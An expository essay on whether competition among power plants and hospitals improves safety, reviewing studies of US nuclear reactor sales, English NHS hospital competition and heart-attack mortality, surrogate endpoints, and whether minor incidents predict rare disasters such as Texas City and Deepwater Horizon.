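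Suppose every reactor has the same constant average of one unplanned shutdown a year, and utilities sell the half that had the most shutdowns last year. By chance alone, those reactors would have averaged about 1.7 shutdowns that year and the others about 0.3. The following year, both groups would average 1. The sold reactors would seem to have improved by 42% and the unsold ones to have become much worse.

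Such a large error is unlikely for two reasons. Except in California, utilities sold their nuclear plants in every state where regulators prompted sales of power plants, so they had little opportunity to pick out reactors that had just had a bad year. A long record from before the sales also reduces the error. With ten earlier years of data in the example above, only one of them unusual, the false relative improvement would shrink to about 14%, even if utilities chose which reactors to sell entirely by the latest year's shutdowns.

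Lasting differences between the two groups could cause more trouble. *Unbundling the Atom* (Benson 2019) reports that reactors around the world have become more reliable since the 1970s. If the worst plants had the most room to improve, they would tend to catch up whether or not they were sold. Suppose the sold reactors started with 1.5 shutdowns a year and the others with 1, and good practice could reduce either figure to 0.5. If both groups closed half of that gap, the sold reactors would fall to 1 and the others to 0.75. A researcher comparing the two declines would wrongly conclude that the sales had prevented 0.25 shutdowns a year.

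States might have opened their electricity markets partly because expensive or unreliable nuclear plants had made power costly. Controlling for technology and size would not necessarily remove the resulting bias. A better check is whether the sold reactors were already catching up before they were sold. Hausman plotted unsafe events at sold reactors relative to unsold ones, aligning each reactor's record by its date of sale, which is the right way to look for such a trend. If the sales mattered, the 12 reactors that utilities sold in 2004–07 should also have improved later than the 36 sold by 2002, but this would be a weak test with so few reactors.

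### The replication and the reply

In Lei and Tsai's corrected data on unplanned shutdowns, the smaller benefit of the sales was insignificant both when they left out 2008 and 2009 and when they used only data from before 2008.

The result for the years before 2008 is more damaging. Three-quarters of the sold reactors had changed hands by the end of 2002, so the data through 2007 include at least five years of those reactors' operation under new owners. An owner who loses over $1 million a day during an outage has a reason to act quickly. If the incentive had a large effect on shutdowns, some of that effect should have appeared by then. New maintenance practices and equipment may have taken longer to reduce shutdowns, but then the benefit should have continued after 2009.

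The same result makes regression to the mean a less likely explanation for Hausman's finding. Reactors recovering from a run of bad luck would have improved soon after the sales, but Lei and Tsai found no significant effect in those years. Gradual catching up, a delayed benefit, and chance in 2008 and 2009 all fit the timing better.

Hausman (2019), in *Comment*, responded to the issues Lei and Tsai had raised in a two-page reply in the same journal issue. The dispute concerns unplanned shutdowns, so it doesn't directly affect her results for fires, enforcement actions or radiation exposure. But shutdowns are a primary measure of reactor safety, and the other three outcomes are either rare or open to other explanations, so they can't fully make up for a weak result on shutdowns.

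The dispute doesn't affect the finding that output increased, since that doesn't depend on counting rare events. There is also no sign that the sales made ordinary mishaps much more common, which was the main fear at the time. Lei and Tsai still found a benefit, though a smaller one. Hausman's stronger conclusion, that the sales made reactors safer, is plausible but unproven. It may be true of fires and violations even if shutdowns hardly changed.

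## Which patients go to which hospital

A hospital's patients are different every year, while a nuclear reactor is much the same machine before and after a sale. Governments that want hospitals to compete usually let patients choose where to go, and those choices can change a hospital's death rate even if its care stays the same.

### How a better hospital can have more deaths

Suppose a town has two hospitals. At the better one, 1% of low-risk patients and 8% of high-risk patients die. At the worse one, 2% and 10% die. At first everyone goes to the nearest hospital, and each hospital treats 500 low-risk and 500 high-risk patients. The government then lets patients choose. Sicker people care more about quality, so 300 high-risk patients switch to the better hospital, and 300 low-risk patients switch to the worse one to avoid the queue.

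| | Deaths at the better hospital | Deaths at the worse hospital | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before patients could choose | 500 × 1% + 500 × 8% = 45 (4.5%) | 500 × 2% + 500 × 10% = 60 (6.0%) | 105 |
| After patients could choose | 200 × 1% + 800 × 8% = 66 (6.6%) | 800 × 2% + 200 × 10% = 36 (3.6%) | 102 |

The better hospital's death rate is now nearly twice that of the worse one. Fixed effects would not correct this, because the mix of patients changed within each hospital. Neither hospital improved, but total deaths fell by three because more of the sickest patients got better care.

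If good hospitals tend to be in cities, where patients have many alternatives, and sicker patients seek them out, competition will look more dangerous than it is. If healthier people are more willing to travel for good care, it will look safer than it is. Researchers can adjust for age and recorded illnesses, but records are incomplete and hospitals change how they keep them. Moscelli, Gravelle and Siciliani (2020), in *Hospital competition and quality for non-emergency patients in the English NHS*, note that English patients' records listed more diagnoses after the reforms of the 2000s. This may be partly because hospitals had begun to receive a set price for each type of case, which gave them a reason to record more.

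### Why researchers use heart-attack deaths

To avoid this problem, most researchers have studied heart attacks. *Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?* (Cooper, Gibbons and colleagues, 2011) gives several reasons. Heart attacks are common and often fatal. In 2008, 11.7% of English heart-attack patients died within 30 days, compared with 0.20% of patients who had a planned hip replacement. Prompt, skilled treatment clearly improves survival, and hospitals can't manipulate deaths as easily as waiting times. Ambulances also generally take patients to the nearest hospital, which leaves little room for selection.

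Heart attack deaths are also common enough to largely avoid the problem of small counts. Cooper and colleagues had data on 433,325 patients, about 60,000 of whom died, while Rose's data included only about 980 airline accidents. By contrast, England's roughly 45,000 hip replacements a year would produce only about 90 deaths, spread over more than 200 hospital sites.

Heart-attack deaths are a clean measure largely because competition barely affects where these patients go. The drawback is that hospitals compete for patients who need planned operations, not for heart-attack patients. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that managers improve the whole hospital to attract patients for planned operations, which improves heart-attack care too. They cite research by Nicholas Bloom and others, who found that hospitals with management scores one standard deviation higher had heart-attack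 death rates 0.66 percentage points lower. Heart-attack mortality is therefore a proxy outcome, and it is a good one only if quality rises and falls together across a hospital's services.

### Negotiated prices in the 1990s

England's tax-funded National Health Service (NHS) has tried competition between hospitals twice. From 1991, local health authorities and some family doctors bought care from hospitals and negotiated over price and quality. Patients had little say. The government published no death rates for individual hospitals until 1999, so buyers could compare prices much more easily than quality.

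Propper, Burgess and Green (2000), in *Does Competition between Hospitals Improve the Quality of Care?*, found that hospitals with more competition nearby had higher heart-attack death rates. Moving from a fairly uncompetitive area to a fairly competitive one raised the death rate by only 0.01. They controlled for the mix of patients and for local conditions, but hospitals with many rivals are often in poor inner-city areas, and comparing hospitals at a single point in time can't fully separate the effect of competition from the effect of location.

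A second study used changes in policy. In an early version, Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2003) describe how the government promoted competition until 1995, played it down in 1996 and 1997, and then actively discouraged it. If competition caused deaths, hospitals with many rivals should have done relatively badly in the first period and recovered in the last. In the published version of *Competition and Quality*, Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2008) found that competition increased heart-attack deaths but shortened waiting times. Hospitals seem to have improved the aspects of care that buyers could see at the expense of others.

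The Dorfman-Steiner condition would predict this if competition made buyers more sensitive to price but not to hidden quality. According to Bevan and Skellern's 2011 review, *Does competition between hospitals improve clinical quality?*, the second study concluded that the extra deaths outweighed the gains from new technology.

### Fixed prices after 2006

From January 2006, family doctors had to offer patients a choice of at least four hospitals for planned treatment. The government had also been phasing in a fixed price for each type of treatment, so hospitals could no longer attract patients by charging less. Patients used this choice, and Moscelli and colleagues report that the share of hip-replacement patients who went to their nearest hospital fell from just under 70% in 2002/03 to about 46% in 2010/11.

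The reform applied to all of England at once, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. Researchers assumed that it would put more pressure on hospitals with several rivals nearby than on hospitals with none. Their method was a form of difference-in-differences in which exposure to the reform varies by degree.

Cooper and colleagues compared trends in heart-attack deaths from 2002 to 2008. Before the reform, the trends in more and less competitive areas were similar. Afterward, mortality fell by an extra 0.31 percentage points a year for each additional standard deviation of competition. The average death rate over the period was 13.8%.

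Their estimates also show how the gap opened. In an area with a single hospital, mortality fell by about 1.0 point a year before the reform and 0.6 afterward. In an area with average competition, it fell by about 0.9 points a year before and 1.0 afterward. So the gap between these areas came mostly from slower progress where there was only one hospital. Competition may have prevented a similar slowdown elsewhere. But the same pattern could arise if rural hospitals had been catching up and had largely finished by 2006.

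Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper (2011), in *Death by Market Power*, compared hospitals in 2003 and 2007. After the reform, a 10% lower market concentration was associated with a 2.46% lower death rate from heart attacks, a difference of about a third of a percentage point. Deaths from all other causes also fell, though by less. Hospitals in competitive areas had shorter stays and did not spend more.

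Shorter stays could have hidden some deaths, because Cooper and colleagues counted only those that occurred in the hospital. But Gaynor and colleagues found a similar effect when they counted deaths anywhere within 30 days. They also ran a placebo test, pretending that the reform had happened between 2001 and 2003, and found no effect. However, the heart-attack result depends on the control variables. With only hospital fixed effects, the estimate was less than half as large and not statistically significant. The result for all deaths was more robust.

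Theory predicts this pattern of more deaths under negotiated prices and fewer under fixed prices, but the two periods also differed in other ways. Bevan and Skellern point out that in the 2000s the government published much more information about quality, NHS funding grew by about 5% a year, and some hospitals could keep their surpluses.

Competition doesn't guarantee better care even when prices are fixed. Most American studies of Medicare patients found fewer heart-attack deaths where hospitals faced more competition, but Gautam Gowrisankaran and Robert Town found the opposite in the Los Angeles area. They argued that Medicare was paying hospitals there too little for these patients, which would remove the incentive to compete for them.

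### The dispute over heart attacks and choice

David Cameron, then prime minister, used the work of Cooper and colleagues to defend a bill that would extend competition in the NHS. Allyson Pollock, a public-health professor, and ten others replied in *The Lancet* with *No evidence that patient choice in the NHS saves lives* (Pollock, Macfarlane and colleagues, 2011). Pollock's university, Queen Mary, University of London, issued a statement calling the research by Cooper and colleagues "fundamentally flawed." The main complaint was that nobody had explained why a choice of hospital for a hernia or cataract operation should help people survive heart attacks.

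Pollock and two of the other critics repeated their case in a blog post, and Cooper, Gibbons and colleagues answered each point. The critics had argued that heart-attack deaths fell because of better prevention and cardiac care. Cooper and colleagues replied that they had never credited competition with the national decline, only with the difference between areas after 2006. That is a fair reply, but a national improvement can still reach some areas sooner than others.

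The government launched a major program against heart disease in 2000, which Bevan and Skellern considered a serious potential confounder. When Gaynor and colleagues tested for this by controlling for ambulance response times and the use of various heart treatments, the estimated benefit of competition became larger. The biggest improvement had come from clot-dissolving drugs, whose use increased mostly in rural areas, where hospitals had fewer rivals. The heart program is therefore unlikely to explain their result. This evidence is less reassuring about the trends that Cooper and colleagues found, because a rural improvement that tapered off around 2006 could have misled them.

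The critics also noted that only about half of patients remembered being offered a choice. Cooper and colleagues answered that this was enough to give hospitals a strong financial incentive. They seem to be right, because a hospital can lose a lot of revenue even if most of its patients never consider going elsewhere.

The critics' best point is that the mechanism is missing. Cooper and colleagues again pointed to better management, and noted that hospitals with more heart-attack deaths also had higher overall death rates and longer waits for hip and knee replacements. Both correlations were 0.33, so heart-attack mortality accounts for only about 11% of the variation in each of the other measures.

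Bevan and Skellern called the two studies "serious and rigorous" but interpreted them more narrowly. Competition for planned patients could just as plausibly have drawn managers' attention away from emergencies. The studies are good evidence that this did not happen, at least for heart attacks, but they don't show whether planned surgery improved.

### Whether quality moves together across services

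Several researchers have checked whether hospitals that are good at one thing are good at others. Bevan and Skellern found no significant relation between English hospitals' overall death rates and how much patients said they benefited from hernia repairs or hip replacements. Moscelli and colleagues found only weak correlations between death rates for emergency patients and readmission rates after planned surgery, and the only statistically significant ones were negative.

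Colla, Bynum and colleagues (2016) compared 1,376 U.S. hospitals in *Hospital Competition, Quality, and Expenditures in the U.S. Medicare Population*. The correlation between heart-attack deaths and complications after hip or knee replacement was essentially zero, while that between hip and knee complications was 0.285.

Low correlations don't necessarily mean that quality is unrelated, because chance blurs each hospital's record. If "reliability" is the share of the variation between hospitals that reflects real differences, then:

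recorded correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of first measure × reliability of second measure)

The hospitals in this sample averaged 97 heart-attack patients, 44 hip replacements and 107 knee replacements. If true rates of death or complications differed between hospitals with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the reliabilities would be roughly 0.23 for heart attacks, 0.17 for hips and 0.35 for knees. Even if the best hospitals for heart attacks were always the best for hips, the recorded correlation would be only about 0.20. The same assumption for hips and knees would give a correlation of about 0.24.

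The recorded figure for hips and knees is close to that maximum, so a hospital's quality is probably much the same for both operations, as one would expect when the same surgical teams perform them. For heart attacks and hips, the figure is near zero instead of 0.20. With over 1,300 hospitals, chance is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Heart-attack deaths therefore seem a poor guide to the quality of planned surgery, at least in the United States.

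### Planned surgery and other emergencies

The direct approach is to study the operations that hospitals compete for, as Moscelli and colleagues did for hip replacements, knee replacements and coronary bypass surgery in England from 2002/03 to 2010/11. Few of these patients die, so the main outcome was whether they were readmitted to a hospital as an emergency within 28 days of going home. *Heterogeneous effects of patient choice and hospital competition on mortality* (Moscelli, Gravelle and colleagues, 2018) used a similar design to study deaths from heart attacks, hip fractures and strokes among patients aged 35 to 74.

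| Condition | Outcome | Average risk | Estimated effect of the 2006 reform at average competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hip replacement (planned) | Emergency readmission | 5.74% | +0.57 points |
| Knee replacement (planned) | Emergency readmission | 1.69% | +0.30 points |
| Coronary bypass (planned) | Emergency readmission or death | 1.1% for death | No significant change |
| Hip fracture (emergency) | Death within 30 days | 3.5% | −0.62 points (95% interval −1.22 to −0.01) |
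| Heart attack (emergency) | Death within 30 days | 6.99% | −0.18 points (−0.91 to +0.56) |
| Stroke (emergency) | Death within 30 days | 16.55% | −0.16 points (−1.12 to +0.79) |

So the reform seems to have made hip and knee replacements worse where hospitals had more rivals. In relative terms, readmissions rose by about a tenth for hips and a fifth for knees. But the published effects are probably too large. Both studies measured competition as 1 divided by the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, and compared the average hospital, which scored about 2.7 in the surgery study, with one that scored 0. No hospital can score 0, because even a hospital with no rivals scores 1. Measured against a hospital with no rivals, the effects would be more than a third smaller, at about 0.36 points for hips and 0.19 for knees.

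Readmissions are also an imperfect measure. Hospitals with more rivals shortened their patients' stays, and a complication on the sixth day counts as a readmission only if the patient has already gone home. Some of the increase in readmissions may therefore come from complications that would previously have appeared during the hospital stay. But waiting times at these hospitals also worsened relative to other hospitals', which is harder to attribute to a measurement problem.

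Moscelli and colleagues suggest that hospitals were losing money on these operations. Public hospitals may accept some losses because they care about patients. When patients become more responsive to quality, good care attracts more loss-making cases, so the hospital has a reason to let quality slip and waiting times grow. This answers Cooper and colleagues, who had said that their critics offered no theory of how competition at fixed prices could harm care.

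The accounts fit this explanation only loosely. In 2009–11, hospitals lost an average of £750 on each knee replacement, £485 on each hip replacement and £370 on each bypass. It would be surprising if the £115 difference between hip replacement and bypass explained why only the former got worse. Only 47 hospital sites performed bypass surgery, compared with more than 230 for each of the others, so the study may have had too little power to detect a change in bypass surgery.

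Competition probably benefited heart-attack patients less than the first studies suggested. With simpler controls, Moscelli and colleagues found a reduction in deaths that was significant only at the 10% level. The reduction shrank when they distinguished between types of heart attack and allowed the effects of age and other illnesses to change after 2006. The largest fall in deaths within their confidence interval is 13%, at a hospital with average competition. Taken at face value, the estimate from Gaynor and colleagues implies a fall of about 21% at a hospital in a market with 2.6 equal competitors, including itself, compared with a monopoly. This comparison is rough because the two studies measured competition differently.

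Of the three emergencies, only hip fractures showed a significant improvement, and the interval barely excludes zero. If the improvement is real, it is striking that results for planned hip replacements got worse at the same time, since the same surgeons often treat both groups. Hospitals may have shifted effort from planned patients to emergencies, perhaps because patients judge a hospital by its death rate.

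Even if both findings are right, the reform may not have been harmful overall. By the published estimates, it would have caused roughly 390 extra readmissions a year after hip and knee replacements and prevented about 60 deaths from hip fractures. Patients could also gain by switching to better hospitals, as in the example of the two hospitals. Moscelli and colleagues cite a study by Gaynor, Propper and Stephan Seiler, which found that deaths after bypass surgery fell because patients switched in this way.

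The American results are different again. Colla and colleagues expected competition to help most with hip and knee replacements, because these operations are profitable and patients have time to choose, but they found almost no relation between competition and quality for these operations. One possible reason is that patients could look up a hospital's heart-attack death rate but not its complication rate after joint surgery.

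A simple comparison showed fewer deaths among heart attack patients in more competitive markets, but the effect was not statistically significant when Colla and colleagues used an instrumental variable.

Patients with advanced dementia, who are often unprofitable for hospitals, fared worse. In more competitive markets, hospitals more often gave them feeding tubes in their last six months of life, which doctors generally regard as poor care. An increase of two standard deviations in competition raised the share of these patients given feeding tubes by 1.4 percentage points, compared with an average of 6.2%. This is consistent with competition harming patients whom hospitals would rather not attract, but the result was only marginally significant with the instrumental variable. The study also compared hospitals at a single point in time, so lasting differences between them could explain some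 of its findings.

### What the statistical remedies assume

Three techniques for dealing with selection recur in this research, all of them based on instrumental variables.

The most common solution is to calculate competition from predicted patient flows, because a hospital's own quality can influence the actual ones. Researchers first estimate how distance affects patients' choice of hospital. They use this estimate to predict what share of each neighborhood's patients would go to each hospital if quality played no part. They then calculate the Herfindahl-Hirschman index from these predicted shares.

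Predicting patient flows from where people live assumes that their location in relation to hospitals is unrelated to the quality of care or to hidden illness. Cooper and colleagues argue that most English hospital locations are a historical accident and have changed little since the NHS began in 1948. But cities have more hospitals and differ from the countryside in many other ways. Gaynor and colleagues also used hospitals' size and teaching status in their predictions, which could reflect quality. Above all, predicted flows correct only the measure of competition, so death rates are still misleading if sicker patients go to better hospitals.

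Control functions address that second problem. Moscelli and colleagues first predicted each patient's choice of hospital, mainly from distance. They then calculated a residual:

residual = actual choice (1 or 0) − predicted probability

A patient who had a 10% chance of choosing a distant hospital and went there has a residual of 0.9. Something other than distance influenced that choice, possibly an illness that the records don't show. Including the residuals when predicting readmissions helps remove the effect of such hidden differences. Including them increased the estimated harm from competition by about a fifth for hip replacements and doubled it for knee replacements.

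The method works only if distance affects readmission solely through the choice of hospital. This assumption is questionable because people who live far from any hospital may be less likely to return with a minor problem. Moscelli and colleagues tried to allow for this by controlling for the distance to the nearest large emergency department.

Bloom and colleagues instead used differences in hospital numbers that came from politics. Closing a hospital is unpopular, so governments avoid doing it in constituencies they won or could lose by a few votes. These places have more hospitals than they otherwise would, for reasons that seem unrelated to hospital quality. Bevan and Skellern report that, by this method, one extra rival improved a hospital's management score by 0.4 standard deviations and reduced heart-attack deaths by 9.5%.

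The assumption is that close elections affect patients only through the number of hospitals. Bevan and Skellern suggest that hospitals safe from closure may also be more stable and therefore provide better care. There is some reason to suspect that better management isn't the whole explanation. If one standard deviation of management quality goes with 0.66 points lower mortality, an improvement of 0.4 standard deviations should reduce mortality by about 0.26 points. But 9.5% of the death rate at the time was about 1.3 points, five times as much. Either the management scores don't capture most of what competition improved, or being in a marginal constituency helps hospitals in some other way.

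## Whether frequent harms predict rare disasters

Heart-attack deaths were a poor guide to the quality of planned surgery, even though the same hospitals provide both. Researchers could check this because they had enough patients. Inferring the risk of a meltdown from reactor fires and unplanned shutdowns is a bigger leap, and there have been far too few meltdowns to check it. Hausman acknowledges in an article about her study that the most important risk is a catastrophe, which nobody can measure directly, and that the events she counted are only "presumed to be positively correlated with the risk of disaster."

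The presumption is probably right, since a badly run reactor is likely to have both more fires and a higher chance of a meltdown. But a change that reduces fires won't necessarily reduce the chance of a meltdown too.

### What a proxy outcome has to do

For a frequent harm to serve as a proxy for a rare one, the two should share causes, so that what prevents fires, for example, also prevents meltdowns. Competition should also push those causes in the same direction for both. Finally, the firm should bear a similar share of the damage from each, or its managers will have more reason to prevent one than the other.

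Medical researchers have a similar problem, because a drug trial takes a long time if they have to wait for patients to die. They often measure a surrogate endpoint instead, such as blood pressure in place of strokes. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a definition, quoted in *Informed decision‐making*, a review of such methods. A surrogate is valid if a test for the treatment's effect on it is also a valid test for an effect on the outcome that matters. His main criterion is that once we know the surrogate, knowing the treatment tells us nothing more about the outcome. If competition is the treatment, this means:

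P(disaster | minor events, competition) = P(disaster | minor events)

Under Prentice's criteria, minor events can stand in for disasters only if two firms with the same number of minor events have the same chance of a disaster, even if one is a monopoly and the other is in a price war. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a set of guidelines, calls these criteria conceptually important but of limited use in practice.

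Fleming and Powers (2012), in *Biomarkers and surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, discuss encainide and flecainide, two drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Patients who have irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors were giving the drugs to more than a quarter of a million Americans a year. When researchers compared the drugs with a placebo, 63 of the 755 patients taking them died within an average of ten months, against 26 of the 743 on the placebo. Fleming and Powers say the drugs tripled the death rate, though by these counts it was 2.4 times as high. Nonlethal complications were about equally common in both groups, so counting them would not have revealed the danger either.

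This is the surrogate paradox. The treatment improves the surrogate, and patients with a better surrogate do better, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions, from work by Parast and colleagues, that together rule it out. Applied to competition and minor events, they are:

- Firms with fewer minor events are less likely to have a disaster.
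- Competition reduces minor events.
- Among firms with the same number of minor events, those facing more competition are no more likely to have a disaster.

Hausman presumes the first condition, and her data bear on the second. The third failed for the heart drugs, which apparently killed patients in some way unrelated to the beats they suppressed. To test the third condition directly, researchers would have to count disasters, which the proxy was supposed to let them avoid. Otherwise they have to argue for it from what they know about how disasters happen.

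A proxy can also mislead because it is only a symptom of what causes the harm. Pregnant women with HIV who have fewer of a certain immune cell are more likely to infect their babies, but Fleming and Powers explain that boosting those cells wouldn't protect the baby, because the amount of virus drives both the cell count and the risk of infection. A proxy may also capture only one of several causes. In a Swedish trial of two whooping cough vaccines, the vaccine that produced higher levels of two leading antibodies prevented 58% of cases, while the other prevented 85%.

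Fleming and Powers therefore treat a surrogate as valid only for a particular disease and class of treatments. Similarly, a count of mishaps that predicted disaster risk well when a regulator increased inspections could predict it poorly when firms start competing on price.

### What the firm pays for

Suppose competition leads a firm to reduce its minor events from 100 to 80 a year, while its yearly chance of a disaster rises from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000.

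| | Expected yearly cost before | Expected yearly cost after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor events at $10,000 each | $1 million | $0.8 million | −$0.2 million |
| A disaster costing $10 billion | $1 million | $3 million | +$2 million |

The expected harm added by the higher disaster risk is ten times the harm avoided through fewer minor events. By the power formula for small counts, a study would need about 3.5 firm-years of data in each group to detect the fall in minor events, but about 73,000 to detect the tripling of disaster risk. Even a rise in disaster risk from 1 to 1.2 in 10,000 would cancel the benefit of fewer minor events, and detecting it would take over 4 million firm-years in each group.

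Limited liability can make this change profitable for a firm's owners. If the firm is worth $500 million, they can't lose more than that in a disaster, so the extra risk costs them only $100,000 a year. They save $200,000 a year on minor events, so they gain $100,000 a year, while society as a whole loses $1.8 million. The owners would lose from the change only if the firm were worth more than $1 billion.

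*Why Power Companies Build Nuclear Reactors on Fault Lines* (Ramseyer, 2012) argues that limited liability explains why Tokyo Electric built reactors on the Fukushima coast, where a tsunami struck in 2011. Earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more had hit that coast in 1611, 1793, 1896 and 1933. Japanese law made the company liable for all the damage from an accident, but its shareholders could lose no more than the value of their shares, about $40 billion in total. *Open Comprehensive Nuclear Events Database* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) estimates that the worst nuclear accidents cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

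This is probably only part of the explanation. The prospect of losing $40 billion should have been enough to make the company take tsunamis seriously, so its managers presumably also misjudged the risk. Ramseyer doubts that government ownership would help, because voters can get cheap electricity while other people live near the reactors and pay most of the taxes.

In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act limits what the nuclear industry has to pay for each accident. In 1987, the limit was about $660 million, though Congress has since raised it. Private insurance covered the first $160 million, and every reactor's owner then contributed up to $5 million, no matter whose reactor had failed.

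Dubin and Rothwell (1987), in *Preparing for the Improbable*, modeled how soon a utility would install a safety system that the regulator required without setting a deadline. With contributions of $5 million, the most profitable time to install it was after 3.8 years. Raising the contribution to $65 million shortened this only to 3.6 years, but adding a 30% discount for utilities that installed the system shortened it to 1.65 years. These results come from a model, not observed behavior, but they suggest that higher liability does little if careful and careless firms pay the same.

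Firms also learn less about disasters than about minor events. A firm with 100 minor events a year can soon see whether a new maintenance routine works. But its chance of going 30 years without a disaster is 99.7% if the yearly risk is 1 in 10,000 and 99.1% if it is 3 in 10,000. Competition won't drive out firms that take the greater risk, since nearly all of them will have clean records and lower costs.

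Jackson and Kunreuther (1981), in *Low Probability Events and Determining Acceptable Risk*, report that people often treat a probability below some threshold as zero, even when the possible loss is catastrophic. They say regulators do something similar. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission required reactors to have an emergency cooling system but left serious core overheating out of the accident scenarios it used to evaluate the reactors. So safety regulation won't necessarily make up for a firm's weak incentives.

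Jackson and Kunreuther also question whether expected cost is the right standard. By that standard, one disaster in the example above is equivalent to a million minor events. Many people would accept a somewhat higher expected cost to avoid a catastrophe, and for them the firm's change is even worse than it appears in the table.

### Effort moves toward what is measured

Even a firm that wanted to prevent disasters could have trouble getting its managers to do so. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study a worker who divides limited attention between several tasks. With two tasks, pay might be:

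pay = fixed wage + a₁ × measured result of task 1 + a₂ × measured result of task 2

The worker shifts attention toward whichever task earns more for an extra hour. If nobody can measure the second task, a₂ is zero, and raising a₁ draws attention away from that task. Critics of paying teachers for test scores similarly argue that teachers will neglect curiosity and creative thinking because the tests don't cover them. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that it can be best to pay a fixed wage even when one task is easy to measure.

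Competition can have the same effect as an increase in a₁, even though nobody chose to increase it. It makes preventing shutdowns more valuable to a reactor owner, while preventing meltdowns remains as hard to measure as before.

In their main model, however, the more attention a worker gives to one task, the harder it is to attend to the others. This may be wrong for reactors. If good training and maintenance prevent both shutdowns and meltdowns, a stronger incentive to avoid shutdowns also helps prevent meltdowns. Hausman's optimism depends on something like this, which is plausible for accidents that start with broken equipment. It is less plausible for decisions about whether to stop a reactor that may be unsafe, because output and safety then conflict directly.

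The model also implies some remedies. A firm can give the unmeasured task to separate staff, whose pay doesn't depend on output or injury counts. It can also restrict the competing activity, for example by requiring a shutdown whenever a backup system fails. Workers who own their machines have more reason to look after them, which supports Hausman's view that owners who expect years of profits from a reactor will maintain it.

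### The accident triangle

The case for using frequent harms to predict rare disasters goes back to the 1930s, when the safety researcher Herbert Heinrich analyzed about 50,000 workplace incidents. He concluded that for every major injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 near misses, and drew this as a triangle. His original data are no longer available, so nobody can check the ratio. Small mishaps usually outnumber large ones, but the claim that preventing the small ones will also prevent the large ones is controversial.

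Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, tested the idea on more than 25,000 US mines from 2000 to 2012. Mines with more of the lesser incidents in one year were more likely to have a fatal accident the next. In ISHN's interview *The safety triangle*, Yorio explains that the link to deaths weakened steadily for less severe injuries when the researchers graded severity by days of work lost, but not when they used the regulator's categories.

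So lesser injuries help predict deaths. But the top of this triangle includes any accident that kills a worker, and such accidents are far more common than explosions that kill dozens. Predicting which mines are dangerous is also easier than predicting how a change will affect safety. Similarly, in medicine, irregular heartbeats predicted which patients were most likely to die, but suppressing them with these drugs increased deaths. Researchers still dispute whether minor and serious injuries share causes. Yorio and Moore cite one study that found consistent causes and another that found distinct ones.

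In *Balanced approach to serious injury and fatality prevention* (June 2026), Bayona, Hallowell and colleagues noted that nonfatal injuries in construction have fallen for decades, while deaths have been much harder to reduce. Under-reporting of minor injuries may explain some of that gap. But they argue that serious injuries differ in kind from minor ones, because they happen when people lose control of a lot of energy, such as in a suspended load or a fall from a height.

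They therefore measured the share of these high-energy hazards that had a direct safeguard, one that still works if somebody makes a mistake. Across 31 utility and construction organizations, those with a higher share had fewer serious injuries and deaths over the long run. Organizations with lower past injury rates also controlled these hazards better later, so the ordinary injury rate had some predictive value. The sample was small, and good management could explain both results. Still, checking for dangerous conditions seems more promising than counting cuts and sprains.

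### Texas City and Deepwater Horizon

Injury rates can be a poor guide to the risk of disaster. In March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, which escaped from a vent stack and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring about 180. The US Chemical Safety Board found that managers had relied on the refinery's low injury rate, which misled them about the danger. Injury rates mostly reflect hazards such as slips and falls, and precautions against those do little to prevent workers from overfilling a tower.

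In April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and caused a huge oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. The rig had gone seven years without an injury serious enough to make a worker miss work. Managers from BP and from Transocean, which owned the rig, were on board that day partly to congratulate the crew on its safety record. Transocean later called 2010 its best year ever for safety by its usual statistics, and took this into account when setting executives' bonuses.

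The Texas City and Deepwater Horizon disasters both had earlier warnings that were more relevant than injury rates. The Chemical Safety Board counted eight earlier serious releases from the same vent stack at Texas City. Four months before the Deepwater Horizon explosion, another Transocean crew nearly lost control of a well in the North Sea in a similar way. These events didn't injure anyone, so injury rates would not have included them.

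However, people study these cases because they ended in disaster. A fair test would also have to include the many sites with low injury rates that never had an explosion. The two cases show that a site with a low injury rate can still be very dangerous, but they don't show that such sites are generally more dangerous than others. The new US airlines of the early 1980s may have been a milder example, with an ordinary accident rate overall but more fatal accidents.

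The spill also shows that legal limits don't always determine what a firm pays. US law capped damages for an offshore spill at $75 million, apart from cleanup costs, but BP waived the cap and eventually paid more than $60 billion, which would have bankrupted a smaller company.

### Precursors at nuclear reactors

Precursor analysis is the best case for using near misses, because it weights each one by how close it came to disaster. A precursor is an event that completes part of the path to an accident, such as the loss of several backup systems at once. Staff at Oak Ridge National Laboratory pioneered the method for reactors, according to the laboratory's *Nuclear Safety* (1996).

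The method builds on probabilistic risk assessment, in which engineers list everything that could start an accident and trace which safeguards would then have to fail. For example, suppose a reactor loses outside power once every ten years, its backup generators then fail 1 time in 1,000, and its operators then fail to restore cooling 1 time in 10:

0.1 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 1 in 100,000 per year

Adding up the frequencies of all such sequences gives the expected frequency of core damage. The international guideline for operating reactors is at most 1 in 10,000 per year.

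If the reactor actually loses outside power and its generators fail, those two steps have already happened, and the remaining chance of core damage is 1 in 10. Analysts can add up these remaining chances for all the precursors in an industry:

estimated hazard rate = sum of remaining chances ÷ reactor-years

Suppose reactors run for 1,000 reactor-years without core damage, but 20 events each leave a 1 in 1,000 chance of it and two others each leave a 1 in 100 chance. These chances add up to 0.04, so the estimated rate of core damage is 0.04 ÷ 1,000, or 4 in 100,000 per reactor-year. If we knew only that no core damage had occurred, the rule of three would show that the rate is probably below 3 in 1,000, a limit 75 times higher than the estimate.

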